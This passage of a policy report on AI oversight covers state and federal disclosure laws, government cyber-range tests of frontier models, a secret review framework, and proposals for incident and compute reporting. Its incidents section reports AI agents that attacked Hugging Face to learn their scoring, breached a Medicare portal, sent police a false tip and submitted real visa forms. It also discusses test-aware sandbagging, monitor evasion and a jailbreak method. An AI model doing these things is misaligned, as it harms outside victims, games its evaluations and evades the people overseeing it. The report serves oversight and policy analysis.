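- Section 102 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and make it responsible for both systems.

If section 111 stays close to SB 53, the federal government would still not learn where the clusters are or who rents them. The main gain would be a single national body to receive the reports, with technical staff and outside auditors to check companies' claims. A single training run at the 10²⁶ threshold costs an estimated $140 million, which is more than the $100 million.

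Tam writes that several other bipartisan proposals would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release or ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November. Like the data-centre bills, they will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

In the meantime, the federal government relies on companies' promises. In September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to monitor their models' capabilities, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the resulting reports. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* describes the accord as voluntary and nonbinding. Board oversight may improve a company's decisions, but a government learns the audit results only if the company shares them.

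### State or federal authority

Supporters of federal authority argue that a California law in practice governs companies across the country. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told the magazine Reason that any comprehensive AI regulation in California would probably become the national standard, because so many AI companies are based there and the state's market is so large. In testimony for the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer (2025), of the free-market R Street Institute, urged Congress to adopt a national framework promptly. The trade group CCIA adds that conflicting state laws are expensive to follow and would hurt start-ups.

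The complaint about costs is weak for the frontier laws, which use similar definitions and place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA is also concerned about state laws on chatbots and on uses such as education and therapy, where conflicting rules could affect much smaller companies. Rinehart's point is stronger, because only Californians elect the legislators who decide what every leading developer has to disclose. A disclosure law has a mild effect on other Americans, who can also read the published documents. A state law that could block a release would affect them much more.

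A federal agency could also compare a developer's report with export records and classified intelligence, which a state emergency office doesn't normally have.

The states' main argument is that the federal government has not acted. Illinois legislator Daniel Didech said he would prefer a strong federal law to 50 different state laws, but that federal inaction had left states no choice. The states' record so far gives some support to letting them legislate. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, and suggests that Congress could use these experiments as a blueprint.

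The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A 2025 presidential order aimed to block state AI safety legislation, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026) describes an order that creates obstacles for states that regulate AI in certain ways and leaves them fewer routes to funding. SB 53 remains in force despite this pressure.

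A bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. There could be a dispute over whether this covers SB 53, since a duty to publish a safety framework regulates development only indirectly. If the state duties ended immediately and the federal system took 18 months to start working, governments would receive no compulsory reports during those 18 months.

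Bonta has opposed every federal attempt to stop states from regulating large AI models, but in 2026 he and a bipartisan group of attorneys general asked Congress to regulate them too. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states' laws already let developers meet some of their duties by following federal standards that are substantially equivalent or stricter. In California this applies to incident reports. OES must first approve the federal standard, and the developer must then declare that it will follow it. A developer that then fails to meet the standard also violates California law.

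## Capability tests by government institutes

In the reports that California collects, developers summarize what their own models can do. Officials who want an independent assessment have to test the models. Britain set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years.

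In April and May 2026, government institutes tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic ran an early-access programme for it called Project Glasswing.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

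AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

A capture-the-flag task tests one skill, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps on several machines. The researchers therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range (a simulated network with deliberate weaknesses) that imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

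The model started with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. It could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network had no active defenders and no security software to stop the model, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure provides little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

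AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

### What the tests added

Officials might have inferred from a figure for training compute that Mythos Preview was among the most capable models, but not that it could take over a small company's network without help. The two versions of Mythos Preview probably differ little in training compute. A notice to the European Commission gives compute to two significant figures, so it might have been the same for both. Officials would have needed a test to find out that the newer version was better at attacking networks.

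Company documents can describe dangerous skills directly, but each company chooses its own tests. AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same range with the same token budget, so officials could see that a second company's model had reached the same level within weeks. This matters for policy because restricting access to one model gains little time if a competitor is about to release another.

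AISI first used the results to warn businesses that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. It recommended regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate well below or above 30%. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 6.7%, the chance of no success in ten attempts would be 50%, of one success 36% and of two successes 11.5%, leaving a 2.5% chance of three or more. If the true rate were 65%, the chance of three or fewer successes would also be about 2.5%.

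| Successes in 10 attempts | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 | 26% to 88% |

The completions on The Last Ones are weak evidence that the newer version of Mythos Preview is better, because the intervals for three and six successes overlap widely. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement much more likely, since the older version never completed that range.

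The average number of steps completed provides more information than the number of full completions because it distinguishes a failed attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 5. With 100 attempts and 30 successes, the interval for the success rate would narrow to between 21% and 40%, but each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. That many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so a hundred such attempts would cost about $8,500. A government can afford that, but the researchers also need time and access to the model.

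For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters, because one success proves that the model can do the task and an attacker can try again. With five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 30% at a true rate of 7%, 83% at a rate of 30% and over 99% at a rate of 65%. Real attempts are not independent, because a failed attack may alert the defenders. A model that fails all ten test attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 31%.

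### What else changes the score

A model's score can depend heavily on its token budget. AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks, compared with 100 million on the ranges, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. The researchers expect scores on the ranges to keep rising beyond 100 million tokens. An official who reads that a model cannot do something should therefore ask how many tokens the testers allowed.

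Test results also depend on the scaffold, the software a model needs to run commands, read their output and continue for many steps. AISI uses a simple scaffold, so its tests understate what a determined attacker with better software could achieve.

Testers also have to decide whether to leave the developer's safeguards on. Testing without them measures the most the model can do, which is what matters if someone steals the weights, while testing with them measures what an ordinary customer could get from the product. Neither result can replace the other, so a report that omits the setting is hard to use.

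The model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned. AISI did not report in its two posts on Mythos Preview whether the model recognised the range as a simulation. This problem affects failures more than successes, because a model could fail on purpose to hide a skill but can't complete a 32-step attack without having it.

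Finally, the tests can become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, so a stronger model could not score higher on them. AISI is building harder ranges with active defenders.

### Executive Order 14409

The United States chose a more secretive approach. In May 2026, President Trump abandoned a draft executive order hours before its signing ceremony because he worried about slowing American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, reduced this to 30 days.

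*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified set of benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides whether a model qualifies. The departments had the same deadline to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early.

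The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also points out that the order relies on existing budgets.

The White House finished the framework by its early-August deadline, according to an official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials then showed the framework to selected companies but decided not to publish it. Much of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026).

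| Question | The order | The framework, as reported | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which models?** | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What these terms mean |
| **How long is the review?** | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, with limits on employees' access, secure storage and detailed access logs | When the period starts, and whether officials can extend it |
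| **Who reviews the model?** | The NSA director decides whether it is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration | How a developer can object |
| **Who gets early access?** | Partners that the developer and the government select together | No clear criteria | Whether foreign governments qualify |

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. The test results will then apply to something close to the final product, but they will come after the developer has paid for training and announced its plans to customers.

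### The Fable 5 suspension and GPT-5.6

The government restricted access to two new models long before the framework was ready. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from accessing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to shut off both models for all customers to comply.

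The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards. The company said the method was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before release without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber skills.

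This account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake, and the public has not seen the government's evidence. But a test could largely have settled the disagreement. Officials could have given Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 the same software and compared the flaws each model found. If the results were the same, the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision for following no formal testing process or agreed threshold, and attributed it to a jailbreak report apparently made by Amazon.

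The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog discusses whether the export regulations cover access to a model's outputs. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which was to create the category for model weights.

The Commerce Department later lifted the controls and Anthropic restored access, according to Free Press Journal. The shutdown had lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group for the first two weeks. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both argue that the government used its "voluntary" system to shape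 the release terms of two leading models within weeks.

That description fits the order's practical effect better than its legal terms. The order does not prohibit anyone from releasing a model, but a company that has seen the government shut off a competitor's product in one evening has a strong reason to cooperate.

### Who gets a restricted model

When a developer restricts a model, only organisations on the access list can use it to find and repair their security flaws before attackers have similar tools. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get help. De Mooy says that about 100 organisations had approval in early August and that no criteria for approval have been published. A hospital that isn't on the list can't tell whether officials rejected it or never considered it.

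According to Tom's Hardware, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could also use their influence over the list to punish companies in conflict with the administration. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

The British institute, AISI, tested Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it access. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework lets developers share covered models with other governments during the review. If it does not, AISI would have to wait to test them, and businesses that rely on its warnings would have to wait too.

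### Secret or published criteria

Institutes have good reasons to keep their benchmark questions and other test details secret. A developer could train its model on published questions, deliberately or because they ended up in its training data, and the scores would then be meaningless. Realistic cyber tests may contain working attack methods. A published threshold could encourage developers to stay just below it. Companies will share an unreleased model more readily if they trust the government to keep information about it confidential.

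De Mooy accepts that officials should classify some technical details but wants them to publish the rest of the process. She points out that export rules have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key lengths and chip performance levels at which controls began, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could name the kinds of cyber capability that lead to a review, limit how long a review can take, and allow release when that time runs out. It would also give the developer written reasons and a way to appeal, and publish the number of reviews and their outcomes each year.

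Smaller developers have complained most about the secrecy. Fortune (2026) reports that neither the public nor much of the industry knew the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. A developer may ask the government whether its model is covered, but one not invited to the briefings has little basis for deciding when to ask. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right demanded publication in September.

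The arguments for secrecy apply to the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but not to the length of a review, the right to appeal or the number of models reviewed, because disclosing these would not help anyone cheat on a test or attack a network. The British tests suggest that publishing results does little harm. AISI disclosed the number of steps, the token budget and the scores, and its ranges remained useful for comparing later models. However, disclosure was less risky for AISI because it was not using a score to decide whether a company could release its product.

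The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Conner described it as unpublished on 13 October. It does not appear to have been released since.

### Testing Chinese open-weight models

The American framework leaves out open models, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights can skip the review, even though it can't withdraw them after release. But once the weights are public, officials can download the model and test it on their own computers for as long as they like, without the developer's permission.

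Under Trump's AI Action Plan, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) must evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, although DeepSeek had presented it as roughly equal to current American models. The tests covered cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and placed the model near GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

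The same article questions CAISI's claim that the gap between the two countries is growing. An index by the research company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap, and the article suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. A government body that wants to show its country is ahead may well choose favourable tests, but results can also differ between tests without any bias. For example, AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro only five months behind on short cyber tasks, where it matched Claude Opus 4.5. On The Last Ones, it did worse than a model released seven months before it that had not been at the frontier.

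Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy. But on 23 July CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If the report was right, the instruction either did not apply to Chinese models or did not last.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the results. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test, measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known Chrome browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 is another Chinese open-weight model.

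| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ExploitBench, average score** | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| **Flaws that gave the model full control** | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| **The Last Ones, average steps of 32** | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. Its true success rate could be from 0.3% to 45%, but one success shows that an open-weight model can complete the attack.

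The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, but customers get them with safeguards on. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resistance. The table therefore compares the models' abilities fairly but overstates the practical difference for a criminal who has only the public versions.

### How long before an ability spreads

In July, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber tasks. It matched the best open models with closed models that had similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 on the ranges. The two closed models came out in February 2026 and November 2025, so the lag was four to seven months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

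Kimi K3 fits this estimated lag. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. The estimate for the cyber ranges is weaker than the one for the short tasks because AISI has only a few ranges, and a model may stall on them because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the cyber skills. The researchers also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

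AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. If the same lag applied to the abilities Mythos Preview showed in April, an open model with similar abilities would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned against this extrapolation because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, which developers of open models might take longer to match.

Lower costs could shorten the preparation time. Using the full 100 million tokens on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the two Opus models. A cheap model that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if an attacker runs it against thousands of poorly defended networks. A government cannot switch off a model that people have already downloaded, so the lag sets a rough deadline for getting hospitals and utilities to fix known flaws.

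## AI used inside the companies before release

Government institutes usually receive a model when it is nearly ready for release. By then, its developer may have spent months testing it and using it for research. In the summer of 2026, several models acted outside their developers' control during this stage and reached the computer systems of other organisations, including government agencies.

### Who knew what, and when

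Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that work through long tasks with little supervision) when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out and moved to contain them. OpenAI told the European Commission of its role before telling the public. It published the technical report on 26 August, the same day that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

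An earlier incident took longer to become public. In June, OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal of Services Australia, the government agency that pays the country's public health benefits. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company. That puts the notice between 24 August and 22 September, and the public knew of the incident by October.

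Anthropic had similar delays. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. Another test required a model to fill in a practice copy of an American visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

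| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Victim knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, without OpenAI's help | Of the attack on 16 July; of OpenAI's role after 20 July |
| **Medicare portal** (OpenAI) | June | At some point in the next 84 days | 84 days after the breach, from OpenAI | By October |
| **Philadelphia police** (Anthropic) | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October, from Anthropic | By 9 October |

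A TechRadar article counts roughly 30 incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. Its author, whose company sells security services, puts the true number above 80. In mid-September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, and disclosed six more incidents at the same time (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

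### What rules tied to release would have missed

If a developer had planned to release a model to trusted partners on 1 October, the 30-day limit in Executive Order 14409 means officials would have received it on 1 September at the earliest. That is 52 days after the attack on Hugging Face began and 45 days after the false tip to the police. Officials would have received only the model, without an account of what it had done, and they would have received nothing if the developer had decided never to release it. California's transparency reports are also due at release, but its incident reports and quarterly summaries of internal use are not tied to release.

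*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to report an incident to the government within 24 hours of discovering it. An agency could then investigate the cause, with extensive access to query the system. Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face by 21 July.

The rule would have helped the Philadelphia police much less. Anthropic took 72 days to notice the false tip, so the deadline would have fallen 73 days after the event. The 84 days in the Australian case also include the time OpenAI took to notice, which a reporting deadline cannot shorten. Governments would therefore need to require developers to keep logs of what their agents do and check them regularly. A reporting channel for victims would also help. Hugging Face could have given officials the earliest warning of the July attack, even though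 OpenAI was needed to establish whose agents were responsible.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Incident reports cover only the internal use that has gone wrong. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes what developers should disclose about the rest. It covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. It includes models that are also sold to the public, because they can do sensitive work in-house too.

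| Heading | What developers would disclose | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities** | How internal models relate to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on tests of AI research; their share of internal inference | Shows how fast the company is progressing before release | Reveals research strategy and may push rivals to speed up |
| **Usage** | Tasks; how long models work without human direction; how much of their work experts review | Shows how far an accident could spread | Reveals working methods and may attract bad publicity |
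| **Safety mitigations** | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to defeat them; tests for misalignment | Lets outside experts find weaknesses | Could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade the safeguards |
| **Governance** | Prohibited uses; who has access; responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its rules | Shows whether anyone is responsible, and how few people control the models | May discourage a company from examining its own practices closely |

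The share of inference is useful to know because a model that works longer on each problem can achieve more. A company that moves chips from customers to internal research may gain new abilities without training a new model, and figures for training compute would not reveal the gain. The researchers would have companies give exact figures to regulators or outside evaluators and publish only summaries, because competitors who saw such a shift might copy it.

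Even a high review rate can leave enough unchecked changes to pose a risk. If agents make 10,000 changes a month to the software that trains the next model, and experts review 95% of them, 500 still go in without a human check. A misaligned model could use such changes to insert a weakness into its successor or corrupt its training data.

Charnock and colleagues write that a company can usually make public the safety methods that shape a model's behaviour, but should share the details of its monitoring systems only through secure channels. Letting outsiders test those systems can reveal weaknesses that the company would otherwise have to find alone. David Rein of METR, for example, spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

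Disclosing all of this would burden companies, so the researchers prioritise four items that they expect to be very useful with little burden or risk: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, which safeguards are in place, and how much of the work on training software a human expert reviews. They propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Reports tied to a model's release would leave out research that doesn't lead to that model. A quarterly report can be short if little has changed. However, the company decides which changes are significant, and it has a reason to count few of them.

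Nobody outside the companies can easily check their answers either. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That seems optimistic for a company whose next model is worth billions, particularly if no outsider can compare the record with the facts. They also mention a stronger remedy, which is outside assessment. In 2026, METR carried out the first assessment of internal use to cover several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine the strongest models they use in-house.

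### How much AI research AI does

Developers have begun to publish figures on one internal use of AI, building its successors. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

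The index grades work by its level of automation. The 26% refers to AL4, the level at which Claude leads the work under human supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that grades too generously could inflate the figure, and switching to a new model could change it from one month to the next. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to come from grading alone, but the exact figure deserves little confidence until outsiders have rated a sample of the same tasks.

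Even an accurate 26% would not mean that research had become much faster. Suppose the figure is a share of working time, Claude does this part instantly, and the other 74% takes as long as before:

speed-up = 1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35

The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, since people spend time supervising it. Charnock and colleagues cite another Anthropic figure, an average fourfold gain in productivity among staff who used Mythos Preview. This figure also overstates the effect on research if experiments have to wait for chips. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for chips and the other half of the work gets done four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original time, which is 1.6 times as fast.

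OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration* (2026), it defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

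Independent evidence also suggests that the speed-up is not large. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and later models may do better. A larger study of software development in general, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. If the same holds inside AI companies, the share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to how much sooner the next model will arrive.

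According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has also published how the perplexity of its base models (models before post-training) has changed over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. An auditor could reproduce this calculation more easily than a rating of who "led" a project. However, perplexity leaves out everything a model gains in post-training, and two companies' figures are comparable only if they use the same text and either split it into tokens the same way or correct for the difference.

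Companies publish all of these figures voluntarily, and each chooses its own. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). It is meant to give Washington a closer view of AI's role in this work. Such a requirement would be most useful if it also prescribed a common measure.

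### A ledger of computing time

Computing time is one candidate for such a measure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each developer record every job its chips run and publish the share of computing time that goes into making AI more capable. The aim is to let companies prove that they have slowed down. In the paper's example, a slowdown cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% then goes to serving customers.

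Each entry in the ledger records the hours of chip time, the type of chip, the period and who started the job. The other details depend on the kind of work:

- **Research and development:** the code and datasets, with links to any other jobs and agents that this one started.
- **Inference for customers or staff:** the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. The entry includes a transcript unless the user has an agreement that the company will not keep one.
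- **Monitoring:** the model, the number of tokens and a link to the job it watches.

The links let an auditor follow a chain of work. If an employee starts an agent and the agent starts a training run, the ledger connects all three.

A new chip does more work in an hour than an old one, so the company converts all chip time into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. One of the newer chips at Colossus 2 counts as about 2.5 H100s by peak speed, since it performs 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵. A single ratio is a simplification because the relative speed of two chips depends on the job, so the company would have to publish its ratios.

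People and AI classifiers then sort the jobs. Any work that makes AI more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Here is an invented two-week ledger, with many entries combined into one row and chip time in millions of hours.

| Job | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-equivalent hours | Share | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | GB200 | 3.20 | 8.0 | 40% | Capabilities |
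| Agents improving the training software | GB200 | 1.60 | 4.0 | 20% | Capabilities |
| Answering customers | H100 | 4.00 | 4.0 | 20% | Serving customers |
| Customer conversations later used for training | H100 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 3% | Capabilities |
| Checking for misuse | H100 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 3% | Safeguards |
| Safety research | GB200 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 7% | Other research |
| Idle chips | GB200 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 7% | Idle |
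| **Total** | | **11.12** | **20.0** | **100%** | |

Capabilities research takes 12.6 million of the 20 million hours, or 63%. Without the conversion, it would appear to take 5.4 of 11.12 million, or 49%, because the company uses its fastest chips for research and its older ones for customers. The share also depends on how the company classifies its work. If it counted the agents' work on its training software as safety research, the capabilities share would fall from 63% to 43%, even though every chip would still be doing the same work. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

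Perhaps every two weeks, the public would see only the shares, the conversion ratios, a description of the method, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had not counted as capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of that compute were mislabelled, the sample would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%, but it would rise to 84% over three reports with fresh samples. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description.

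Dean and Larsen recommend starting with the safety frameworks that California already requires and moving as soon as possible to a channel with heavier penalties, such as financial disclosures. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October, so it will be legally liable for what it tells investors. Stricter liability could make executives check the figures carefully, but it can't rule out deliberate fraud or a scheme they don't know about.

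Dean and Larsen think the basic version of the ledger would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. That estimate depends on thorough outside auditing, which nobody has yet tried on this scale. An error of 6% would be small enough to confirm a drop from 66% to 20%. But if the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, it could still be a large amount. Six per cent of the 440,000 chips at Colossus 2 is 26,400 chips, which at 40% utilisation could reach California's threshold for a frontier model, 10²⁶ operations, in about 44 days.

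### The White House Accord

American officials have so far relied on promises for oversight inside the companies. At the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.)

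The companies' promises of internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight were given some deadlines on 3 December, when US officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process to ensure its models do not access outside systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has announced a process, but they will learn little about whether it works unless the companies publish the auditors' findings.

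### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reporting

On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its leaders soon warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". On 15 October, the group adopted its charter and began a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle AI, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting, but two days later Clayton said mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk (2026).

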